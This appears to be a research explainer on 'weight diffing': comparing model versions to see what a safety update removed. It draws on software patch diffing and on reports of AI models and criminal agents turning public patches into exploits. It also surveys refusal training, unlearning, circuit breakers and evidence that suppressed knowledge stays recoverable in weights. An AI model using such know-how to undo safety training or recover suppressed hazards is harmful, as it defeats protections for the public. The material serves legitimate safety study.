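# Can weight differences between model versions reveal the hazards a safety update fixed?

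## Patch diffing in software, and the same idea applied to model weights

Patch diffing means comparing a program before and after a security update to find the flaw the update fixed. Security researchers use it to check a vendor's work, and attackers use it to break into computers whose owners haven't yet installed the update. It works because a fix has to change the program, usually at or near the flaw.

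AI developers also update their models for safety reasons. A company might release a language model, learn that it gives usable answers to questions about making a poison, and release a second version that refuses. Some companies publish open-weight models, so anyone can download the numbers that make the model work (its weights), run the model and modify it. Anyone with both versions can subtract one set of weights from the other in a few minutes. It is harder to determine whether the difference exposes what the company was trying to suppress, as a software patch exposes a bug, because a language model is very different from a program.

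### How patch diffing works

The attacker first needs both versions, which are rarely difficult to get. An open-source project keeps its full code history in a public repository, and a vendor of closed software has to give its customers the new version. Microsoft posts most of its patched Windows files in a public catalogue on the second Tuesday of each month.

Then the attacker has to match the parts of the old version to those of the new one. With source code this takes no effort, because the repository lists the changes line by line. With closed software the attacker has only compiled files, and the compiler may have moved everything to new addresses. Diffing tools therefore match functions, the named blocks that make up a program, by name where the names survive and otherwise by structure. They then discard the functions that are the same in both versions, and after a security update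 few are often left.

Next the attacker reads the remaining functions and works out what was wrong. Suppose the old version copies a user's name into a space with room for 64 characters, and the new version adds one line that rejects longer names. The attacker can infer, without the vendor's explanation, that the old version will write a long name past the end of the space. The attacker can test this guess by running both versions, because an input that crashes the old one but not the new one has almost certainly triggered the patched flaw. The attacker then has to turn the crash into an attack and find machines that still run the old version.

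Security specialists call such a flaw an N-day, because it has been public for some number of days. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not know about. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines. Vendors cause part of this gap. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes corrected source code before it ships the release containing it. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the AI company Anthropic in which the median wait for the Firefox patches was 19 days. The rest of the gap depends on how soon people install the update.

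For a long time, reverse engineering a patch was slow enough to protect most users. The WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, according to Xiao and colleagues, and the public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks to appear in 2023. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took attackers a month or more to exploit.

### What it costs now

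Anthropic's June 2026 test measured how much language models shorten that work. The first part used 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each patch, the models received the public code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and runnable builds from before and after the fix. They did not have the maintainers' test for the bug, a description of the flaw, or internet access. The automatic grader accepted a model's input only if it crashed the old build but not the new one.

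Claude Opus 4.5 managed this for 2 of the 18 patches, Opus 4.8 for 11, and Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, for 14. Mythos Preview produced its first crash after about 12 minutes. The researchers then asked the models to turn crashes into working exploits, which in this test meant reading a secret file that the engine should not be able to reach. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits in roughly 12 hours, and Opus 4.8 produced two. The test was easier than a real attack because the target was the engine without the rest of the browser, and the researchers had already picked out the code changes that fixed security bugs.

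The second part is closer to the situation of someone who holds model weights, because it provided no source code. Xiao and colleagues took 21 flaws in the Windows kernel and gave the models the compiled files from before and after each patch, a function-by-function comparison of the two, the public table of function names, and Microsoft's short advisory. Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched version for 18 of the 21 flaws, for a total of about $2,200. For eight flaws, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. No other model in the test did this for any flaw. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview found a crash for 13 of those.

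Anthropic decides who can use Mythos Preview. The experiment that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026 instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which has no such restriction. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, set out to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, GLM 5.3 received the current Firefox version, a few simple tools and all public information up to the release date. It was told to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, and then worked without help. The model also had to recognise which of the many code changes were security fixes, because Mozilla labels them as ordinary improvements.

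The goal was a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loads. GLM 5.3 achieved this against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Each attempt could take up to 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. Building the test environment and running preliminary trials brought the total cost of the Firefox project to more than $100,000, so $1,000 is the cost of one more attack after that work is done. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack.

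In the Epoch result, the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions combined the flaw behind the published fix with a second flaw that nobody had published. Comparing versions revealed only the first flaw, and the model had to find the second by itself. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next release.

Closed models do not stay ahead of open-weight ones for long at hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM 5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking ability, level with the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for two other recent open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

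Criminals have also automated the procedure. On November 16, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system that its researchers named exploit_agent. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that they found it on an exposed server, next to data stolen from victims. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that several AI agents, some running on models the attackers host themselves, continuously compare the code of widely used software before and after each patch. When a fix appears, the system infers the flaw, then writes and runs an exploit without human direction. The code comments are in Russian, and most of the victims were French websites.

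Google has not said how many of those attacks succeeded. Exploits produced quickly also do not always work. After the developers of the web language PHP patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most failed.

An attacker can sometimes find a bug without seeing the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays the account of an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found a bug before the fix was public, starting from a rough idea of what the bug was about. Knowing only the topic of a software fix can therefore help an attacker considerably. This matters for language models because a comparison of weights may reveal only the topic of a safety update.

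### What there is to compare in a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. To do this, it turns each token in the text so far into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors by matrices, applies some simple nonlinear functions and passes the result to the next layer.

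The entries of those matrices are the weights, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The vectors that the layers compute are the activations, which differ from one text to the next. Activations exist only when someone runs the model on an input, but anyone who has the weights file can inspect it without running the model.

At the top of the stack the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

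p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j.

Suppose that after a request for a poison recipe only two tokens are likely, "Sure" with a logit of 2 and "Sorry" with a logit of 0. "Sure" then has a probability of 0.88. An update that lowers its logit to −2 cuts the probability to 0.12, so the model will mostly refuse. The chemistry the model would have given after "Sure" may still be in the weights, unchanged.

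Training sets the weights. The training program measures how badly the model predicts a batch of text, as a single number L, the loss. It then works out for every weight w how L would change if w rose a little, and nudges w the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. After a great many such steps on a great deal of text, the developer has a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller dataset, for example on conversations in which the assistant turns down dangerous requests. The model that fine-tuning starts from is the base model. A safety update, meaning a change to a released model that should stop a harmful behaviour or remove a dangerous capability, is often fine-tuning of this kind.

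If the developer keeps the architecture the same, each matrix in the new version has a counterpart of the same size and in the same place in the old one. The weight difference is then

ΔW = W_new − W_old

for each matrix in turn. Software has no step this easy. The troublesome business of lining up two compiled programs shrinks to a subtraction, which leaves nothing out: add ΔW to the old weights and the new model comes back exactly.

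Weight diffing only works on open-weight models. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and users reach the model through an interface the developer controls. An outsider can compare the answers of two closed versions but can't subtract one version's weights from the other's.

The complete weight difference is not enough to determine what an update does. Suppose an update changes a small matrix with rows (0.50, −0.20) and (0.10, 0.80) to one with rows (0.51, −0.20) and (0.10, 0.77). The difference, ΔW, has rows (0.01, 0) and (0, −0.03). For an incoming activation x = (1, 2), the update shifts the output by ΔW·x = (0.01, −0.06). For x = (1, 0), it shifts the output by (0.01, 0), so the larger of the two weight changes has no effect. The effect of an update depends on which activations reach the matrix, and ΔW does not include that information.

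Stacking the layers makes it worse. Once an early layer has changed, a later layer receives x′ in place of x, and its output moves by

W_new·x′ − W_old·x = ΔW·x′ + W_old·(x′ − x).

The second term is there even if the later layer's own weights did not change, so a reader who looks only for the matrices with the biggest ΔW can miss where the behaviour shifts. The matrices are also large. An ordinary 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, and a mid-sized model has a couple of hundred matrices of about that size. Researchers can condense them, for example by ranking the main directions in which ΔW acts (its singular vectors), and they can also run both versions and compare activations or outputs.

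### Model diffing

The idea of studying models by their differences came from people who wanted to check that models are safe, not from attackers. It was borrowed from ordinary software practice, where programmers review each change to a program instead of rereading the whole program.

The forum LessWrong has an entry on "model diffing" that traces the term to a post about Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying the internals of neural networks. The post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), reported that Olah's team was working on a systematic way to compare models and describe their differences in terms of high-level concepts. According to the post, the purpose is to let whoever supervises a model's training follow how the model changes and step in if it starts to change for the worse.

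Five years later, a group at Anthropic that included Olah made the comparison with software explicit. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) suggested that one might hope to review a model's safety by looking at how it has changed since the version already in use, just as "we review software in terms of incremental diffs." The paper offered a tool for this, the crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of two models with one shared dictionary of features. It presented the work as preliminary, on the level of a talk at a lab meeting. The phrase "model diffing" caught on, and some researchers now use it only for changes that fine-tuning makes inside a model. In the wider sense, it covers any method of comparing two models, whether by their weights, activations or outputs.

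Researchers are interested in fine-tuning partly because the change it makes is, at least in principle, easier to explain than the whole model. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training and leaves most of what the model knows in place.

Overseers use model diffing to find hazards that an update added, but someone could also treat a safety update like a software patch and look for the hazards it removed. Both would start from the same weight-difference matrices, with the sign reversed, and most methods for one task should work for the other. The fair amount of research on detecting what fine-tuning has added is therefore useful evidence here, because hardly anyone publishes research on reading safety updates with bad intentions.

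### What "reveal" could mean

Revealing a hazard might mean that someone who has both versions of a model, but no announcement or documentation, can tell from the weight difference what the update was about. Their answer could be as coarse as "something to do with chemistry" or as exact as the kind of prompt that used to get past the model's refusals.

A person might also recover a capability without understanding the update. Subtracting ΔW from the new weights restores the old model, including the capability, but this is trivial because anyone who could compute ΔW already had the old model. The more interesting question is whether the difference provides anything the old model alone did not. For instance, it might show where in the network the capability sits, or allow someone to strengthen it or transfer it to another model.

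An attacker who studies a software patch wants to break into someone else's computer that still runs the old version. With an open-weight model, the attacker can generally run the old version directly, because old releases remain available, and if it gave out poison recipes before the update, it still does. The parallel with the patch gap is closer for weaknesses than for capabilities. If an update fixed a way of tricking the model, and some company's chatbot still runs the version without the fix, knowing about the fix could help someone attack that chatbot. Does either the name of the hazard or the recovered capability help someone who already has the old version?

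Model weights differ from software first in what a comparison of two versions shows. A program is divided into functions, each written by a person for a purpose, and a good patch changes as few of them as possible. In the Windows test, the models had a list of the functions that differed and a table of their names. The matrices in a model file have names too, but a typical name gives only the matrix's place in the model, such as the output matrix of the attention part of layer 12, and doesn't indicate any connection to chemistry or malware.

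Training also spreads its changes across the model. The update rule above moves every trainable weight whose slope is not exactly zero, whether or not a human would connect that weight with the hazard. A few thousand examples of refusing to discuss one poison can shift most of the numbers in the file by a small amount, and some of that movement will reflect the tone and length of the examples rather than the poison. Someone reading a software patch can narrow the search by ignoring everything that stayed the same, but fine-tuning may leave very few weights unchanged.

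## What a safety update changes in a model's weights

What a weight difference can reveal depends first on how the developer made the update. Some methods change nearly every weight slightly, some change only three layers, and others leave the weights unchanged.

### Refusal training

The most familiar safety update is refusal training. The developer collects requests that the model should refuse, pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. The simplest version, supervised safety fine-tuning, uses the usual language-model loss, which falls as the model gives the refusal's tokens a higher probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a preferred and a rejected answer to each request. Its loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was before the update.

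Both losses depend only on the model's outputs, so training can spread small changes over almost every weight. But the effect of those changes can be much more orderly than the changes themselves.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found such order in small models that they trained on an artificial language. The language imitated requests like "design a bicycle" (safe), "design a bomb" (unsafe) and "provide the history of bombs" (safe), whose safety depends on the task and the object together. They then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or a simple form of unlearning to teach the models to answer every unsafe input with a single "null" token. They computed ΔW for a matrix in one of the network's last MLPs, the parts of its layers that process each token's vector separately.

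The weight change ΔW affects an activation a along each of its main directions, or singular vectors. The size of the effect along a singular vector v is σ·(v·a), where σ is the strength with which ΔW acts along v. Jain and colleagues calculated this for the top 15 singular vectors. The effect was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones, so although the change was spread over the whole matrix, it acted mainly on inputs the developer wanted the model to refuse. ΔW's output also lay mostly outside the range of outputs the old matrix could produce. As a result, the activations of unsafe inputs bunched together. One direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among them, compared with 12% among safe inputs.

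To check that ΔW caused this, the team rebuilt the matrix as W_old + α·ΔW with different values of α. The two groups of inputs moved further apart as α rose. Values above 1, which exaggerate the update, made the models trained by supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse) without harming their performance on safe inputs. The jailbreaks that still succeeded had activations similar to those of safe inputs, and ΔW had little effect on them. The weight difference therefore contains information about the requests that an update catches but little about those it misses.

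This is the most encouraging early evidence that weight changes could reveal what an update fixed. However, all the unsafe inputs had the same correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the top directions would separate poisons from malware or only forbidden requests from allowed ones. The team also compared real models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, with their chat versions, but those pairs differ by everything Meta did to turn a text predictor into an assistant, which included much more than teaching refusals.

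### Unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) explain in *Who's Harry Potter?* why the obvious method, reversing the usual loss to penalise the model for correctly predicting the unwanted text, works badly. Most of what a model needs to predict the last word of "Hello. My name is Harry" is ordinary English, so the penalty would damage the model's understanding of "my name is" as well as its knowledge of the novels.

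The two Microsoft researchers instead asked what a model that had never read the books would predict at each point, and trained Llama-2 7B to predict that. They estimated these generic predictions in two ways and combined them. For one, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it see Harry Potter everywhere. Any token whose logit rose in this "reinforced" copy probably had to do with the books, so they lowered it:

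v_generic = v_baseline − α·max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a logit of 5 and "her" a logit of 3, and the reinforced copy gives them 7 and 3. With α = 2, the generic logit for "Ron" is 5 − 2·(7 − 5) = 1, while "her" stays at 3 and becomes the likelier word. The other method was to have GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books, with generic replacements ("Skyball" for "Quidditch"), and then record what the original model predicted from text containing the replacements.

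Fine-tuning on these predictions took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training. After 120 steps, the probability that "magic" follows "Harry Potter studies" had dropped from 0.22 to zero, and the model's most likely next word was "the". The method changes the links between names and what follows them, and it does not confine the change to particular layers. The subject is therefore hard to identify from the numbers in ΔW, but a person who ran both versions on text about wizards would notice the difference at once.

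RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on activations. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, computer security and chemistry. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

L = E‖h_new(x_F) − c·u‖² + α·E‖h_new(x_R) − h_old(x_R)‖²

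Here h(x) is the activation at one chosen layer, x_F is a text from the material to forget, and x_R is an ordinary text to retain. E is the average over texts, u is a random direction fixed before training, and c sets how far along u the activation should go. The first term pushes the activations for all hazardous texts toward the same arbitrary point, while the second keeps the activations for ordinary texts where they were. Later layers then receive nearly the same vector for every hazardous question. Dang and colleagues show mathematically that the logits computed from this vector become close to random, which is why the model answers with errors or nonsense.

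*The WMDP Benchmark* at first called the method CUT and used a different direction. The researchers ran the model on "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a keyword such as "bioterrorism", and pushed activations along the difference between the two sets of activations. This version lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%.

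The researchers found that they needed to update only the chosen layer and the two before it. In a model of 32 layers, ΔW is then exactly zero in 29 of them. Someone who subtracts the weights can find the changed layers within minutes and make a good guess at the method, much as a programmer can narrow a software patch to a few functions. The hazardous subject is harder to identify. RMU's random target has no connection with biology, so the only way to infer the subject is from which texts the altered layers divert. The keyword directions in CUT, the older version of RMU, did depend on the subject, so they might in principle reveal more.

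Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, turned the idea behind RMU into a general defence against harmful answers. In their view, refusal training leaves the internal states that produce a harmful answer intact, and a jailbreak only has to get past the refusal to reach them. Circuit breakers interfere with those states directly. The developer runs the original model and the model in training on the same harmful text and compares their activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The loss is

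L_harm = max(0, cos(h_old(x), h_new(x)))

and it reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one. A second term keeps activations on ordinary conversations in place, and its weight grows as training goes on. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this cut the average success rate of a range of attacks from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the model's score on a test of conversation hardly moved (8.05 to 8.00 out of 10). The training examples consist largely of harmful answers with the requests removed. The update therefore depends on what harmful output looks like inside the model, whichever prompt led to it.

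### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

Zou and colleagues trained their circuit breakers as a LoRA adapter, and this affects ΔW as much as the choice of loss does. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the old matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

ΔW = (α/r)·B·A

where r is the rank, usually a small number, and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a circuit-breaker update of just this rank, with adapters on every linear layer from 0 to 20 and 500 training steps on batches of 16 texts.

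After the developer merges the adapter into the weights, ΔW looks as dense as any other weight difference, because the product of B and A can fill every entry. But ΔW acts along at most 16 directions per matrix and, apart from rounding errors, has no effect along the other 4,080. Someone with both versions can detect this and has far fewer directions to interpret.

LoRA updates even stand out in the new weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of whole matrices before and after training. LoRA added strong new singular vectors unlike any of the old ones, known as intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, slightly adjusted the existing directions and almost never added intruders among the ten strongest. In Llama-2 7B, intruders appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, but a LoRA of rank 2,048 trained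 on mathematics had none. These models had learned coding, mathematics, chat and text classification, so extending the results to LoRA safety updates is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

This is compatible with the finding by Jain and colleagues that safety fine-tuning writes into directions the old matrix didn't use. A fully fine-tuned ΔW can point in a new direction and still be too weak to appear among the ten strongest directions of the finished matrix. Subtracting the old weights first makes the change visible.

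In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) studied language models fine-tuned for medicine. They found that fine-tuning added new directions mainly in the MLP layers and mostly amplified existing ones in the attention heads, which move information between tokens. The weights before and after were very similar overall.

### Updates that subtraction can't reach

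A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, propose sending customers a small safety patch between major releases. The patch is a list of 50 learned vectors that the customer's system places in front of every prompt. Training first teaches the patched model to copy a safer model's answers, then uses DPO to favour those answers over the original model's. For Llama-2 7B, the patch is 0.003% of the size of the model, measured in parameters, and it reduced toxicity, gender bias and harmful answers about as much as LoRA adapters roughly 200 times larger. The weights stay frozen, so ΔW is zero, and studying the fix requires examining the 50 vectors or running the model with and without them.

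*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) likewise leaves the weights unchanged and redirects activations while the model runs. This lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the computer security part of WMDP from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than one point. CUT achieved a similar result by changing three layers.

Retraining from scratch causes the opposite problem, a ΔW that is large and nearly meaningless. The most thorough way to keep a model from knowing something is to filter the training data and start again from random weights. But the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary and varies between training runs. For example, one run might produce a layer with two neurons that pass on the inputs x₁ and x₂, followed by a step that computes 3 times the first neuron plus 5 times the second. Another run might produce the same neurons in reverse order,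 followed by a step that computes 5 times the first plus 3 times the second. Both networks compute 3x₁ + 5x₂, yet every weight differs. With thousands of neurons per layer, such reordering hides the effect of the filtering in ΔW, so only the outputs, or the activations after careful matching, are worth comparing.

Some new versions fall in between, because the developer makes them by training the old version further on a large amount of new text. Subtraction still works, but ΔW contains the safety changes along with all the other changes.

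### Task vectors

Whether anyone could separate the safety changes from the rest depends on how weight differences combine. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated the whole weight difference from a round of fine-tuning as one long vector and named it a task vector:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_old

where θ stands for all the weights of a model. They then built new models by the rule

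θ_new = θ_old + λτ

with λ a number of their choosing. Take a model that has just two weights, (0.50, −0.20), which fine-tuning changes to (0.53, −0.24). The task vector is (0.03, −0.04). With λ = 1 the rule gives back the fine-tuned model, and λ = 2 gives (0.56, −0.28), which goes twice as far in the same direction. The same vector added to a sister model with weights (0.47, −0.10) gives (0.50, −0.14).

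This often produces working models, although there is no obvious reason why it should, given how nonlinear a network is. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction. Task vectors can also be added together. An image classifier with two task vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate specialised models, and one with all eight kept 91.2%. The vectors were typically nearly perpendicular to one another, except where the tasks were similar, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers.

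*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) traces the additivity to activations. When two task vectors are added to a model, its activations are roughly the sum of the activations of two models with one vector each. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives a mathematical treatment of the general case, in which a model is θ_old + Σλᵢτᵢ, with a separate λ for each task.

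If a release is roughly such a sum, its safety update is in principle one of the terms. But the update can't be recovered from the sum alone, because many different sets of terms add up to the same total. Someone would need further information to isolate it, such as a second pair of models that differ only by the safety training, or an intermediate version that the developer published.

A team that has the safety part of a weight change on its own can edit it separately. In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) computed a safety patch as a weight difference, deleted entries at random, scaled up the rest to compensate, and added it to the model together with a similar patch against needless refusals. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average success rate of four jailbreak methods fell from 24% to 7.25%, and general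 ability held steady. Because the patch still worked after random deletions, many of its entries are evidently dispensable, which is a reason for caution when inspecting ΔW entry by entry.

Updates can also carry over to related models. In *PORTLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the open-weight model Mistral-7B on various tasks. To imitate a new release, they trained the original model further on other data, then added the old task updates to the result. On a reading test, the new release scored 87.5% alone, 90.2% with the old update added, and 90.7% when fine-tuned afresh. On school mathematics problems, the old update did better than fresh fine-tuning, at 41.3% against 35.0%.

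Khan and colleagues also argue that the difference between the old update and a fresh one is negligible because it is dozens of times smaller than the updated model's weights. This is weak evidence, since nearly any fine-tuning update is tiny compared with the weights it modifies. The accuracies are better evidence, but they come from ordinary tasks and models with a common ancestor. Such a transfer would normally fail between models from separate training runs, because their neurons are in different orders. Within one family of models, then, a ΔW can contain something usable that isn't specific to any one version, unlike a patch for one particular program.

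### Deleting a capability or blocking access to it

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that safety updates leave hazardous knowledge in the weights and block access to it, rather than removing it.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, first show how a model can keep a fact and never express it. The model gets its logits by multiplying its last activation by an output matrix. Suppose one coordinate of that activation is +1 when the right answer is 2005 and −1 when it isn't, and the output matrix adds the same amount to every token's logit in response to this coordinate. The formula for probabilities cancels anything that all the logits share, so the coordinate has no influence on what the model writes, but it is still there. Their theorem makes this precise. Let S be the sensitive fact, R the last activation, Z the token the model produces and C the text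 so far, and let I measure how much one thing reveals about another. Under certain assumptions about noise,

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε²·Var(μ) and I(S; R) ≥ ½·log(1 + N(μ)/s²)

where μ is the average position of the activation along the hidden direction for each value of S, N(μ) measures how widely those positions spread, and s² is the variance of the noise. The number ε is the most that a step along this direction changes any logit, after removing what they all share. When ε is zero, the output reveals nothing, however much the activation contains.

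The theorem proves only that this can happen. To test whether it does, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder at each layer of unlearned models to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations, then tested it on questions it had not seen. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model trained with one common unlearning method answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005. Across three benchmarks, including WMDP, the decoders recovered much of the supposedly forgotten material.

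The verdict on RMU changed with the choice of test. *The WMDP Benchmark* reported that simple linear probes, which only pick among the multiple-choice answers, could not recover the knowledge after unlearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues used decoders that can write free text and found severe leakage.

A decoder trained on some of the forgotten material may supply part of the answer itself. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid this problem by training no decoder. They use the original model, an unlearned version, and a third model trained without the material. They copy the third model's activations at one layer into the original and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. Then they do the same with the unlearned model's activations and divide the second fall by the first. If the log-probability falls by 2.0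 with the third model's activations and by 0.5 with the unlearned model's, the layer scores 0.25, meaning that most of the knowledge is still there. A weighted average over layers gives a score from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased).

As a check, the team scored models trained without 10%, 50% and 100% of the material. For the smallest model size, the scores were 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. Of the 20 measures of unlearning they compared, theirs best distinguished models that had learned the material from models that had not. But it requires a model retrained without the material, which is practical for a small Llama and invented author biographies but usually doesn't exist for a commercial release.

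According to Lee and colleagues, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning by fine-tuning mostly changed how strongly the last layers retrieve stored information and left the information itself in place. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Most of the 12 unlearning methods it tested only suppressed the information, since steering the activations brought it back.

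Deeper erasure seems possible. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained models with a loss that rose whenever a decoder could still extract an answer. After this training, the decoder at layer 28 answered the stag party question with nonsense.

The more thoroughly a developer erases hazardous knowledge from a model, the more directly the weight difference ΔW might point to it. A true deletion would have to alter the weights that hold the knowledge, so ΔW would in principle contain that knowledge with its sign reversed. When an update only blocks access, the knowledge remains in weights that both versions share, so subtraction cancels it out and ΔW contains only the changes that block access.

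### The traces compared

The table groups updates by how they change the weights. The last column lists what each update's structure would allow, whether or not anyone has managed it.

| Type of update | Size and shape of ΔW | What someone could in principle read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training on all weights | Small changes almost everywhere, acting mainly along a few directions | That the update concerns refusals, and which texts those directions respond to |
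| "Who's Harry Potter" unlearning | Changes not confined to chosen layers | Little from the numbers alone; running both versions shows which names have lost their associations |
| RMU | Zero outside three neighbouring layers | The location and probably the method; the subject only through the texts that the layers divert |
| Circuit breakers with LoRA | Low rank (16 in one setup), spread over many layers | The layers involved, and the kinds of harmful text whose activations turn away from the old ones |
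| Learned prefix or run-time redirection | Zero | Nothing; any clues are in the prefix or the accompanying code |
| Further training on much new data | Changes throughout, with safety and other training added together | The safety part only with the help of other related versions |
| Retraining from random weights | Large, with no matching order of neurons | Almost nothing |

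## Reading the weight difference directly

Safety fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, but Jain and colleagues found that in their small models the change acted mainly along a few directions. Someone with both versions of a model could therefore rank the directions in which ΔW acts, keep the strongest, and try to work out what each one does. Most tests of this approach look for behaviours that fine-tuning added rather than suppressed.

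### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ·uᵢ·vᵢᵀ

Each piece consists of two vectors of length 1, u and v, and a number σ that gives its strength. The pieces run from strongest to weakest. The u's are at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. When an activation x reaches the matrix, each piece changes the output by

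σ·(v·x)·u

The piece takes the component of x along v, multiplies it by σ, and adds the result in the direction of u.

Suppose a piece has σ = 0.5, u = (0, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). For the input (3, 4), v·x is 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5, so the output changes by 0.5·5·(0, 1) = (0, 2.5). For the input (4, −3), which has the same length, v·x is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the output doesn't change. So v determines which inputs the piece affects, and u determines the direction in which it changes the output. Flipping the signs of both vectors gives the same piece, so anyone who looks at u alone has to consider −u as well.

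The form of a training step suggests that the strongest pieces reflect the training data. Suppose a matrix W receives the activation x, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the output W·x. The slope with respect to W is then g·xᵀ, so one training step changes W by −η·g·xᵀ. This change is a single piece, with v pointing along x. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that if every step uses the same input, ΔW still has only one piece after any number of steps.

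With many examples, ΔW is a sum of such products. What the examples share adds up, while their differences partly cancel. Suppose g is the same for a thousand examples, and each activation consists of a shared component of length 1 plus a remainder of length 1 in a random direction. The shared components add up to a length of 1,000, while the remainders add up to only about 32, the square root of 1,000.

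Training on a thousand refusals to discuss poisons should therefore leave strong pieces whose v's point to what those requests share. The requests are all about poisons, but they are also all forbidden and may all be short questions in English. The decomposition doesn't separate or label these properties.

### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, compares the main directions of ΔW with activations from real conversations. A language model keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds to it. This running total is called the residual stream. In each layer, the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix add to it. WeightWatch decomposes ΔW for both matrices and keeps the 20 strongest u's from each, for 40 directions per layer. It uses the u's because they lie in the residual stream, where they are easy to compare with activations. The v's of these two matrices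 describe patterns inside the layer.

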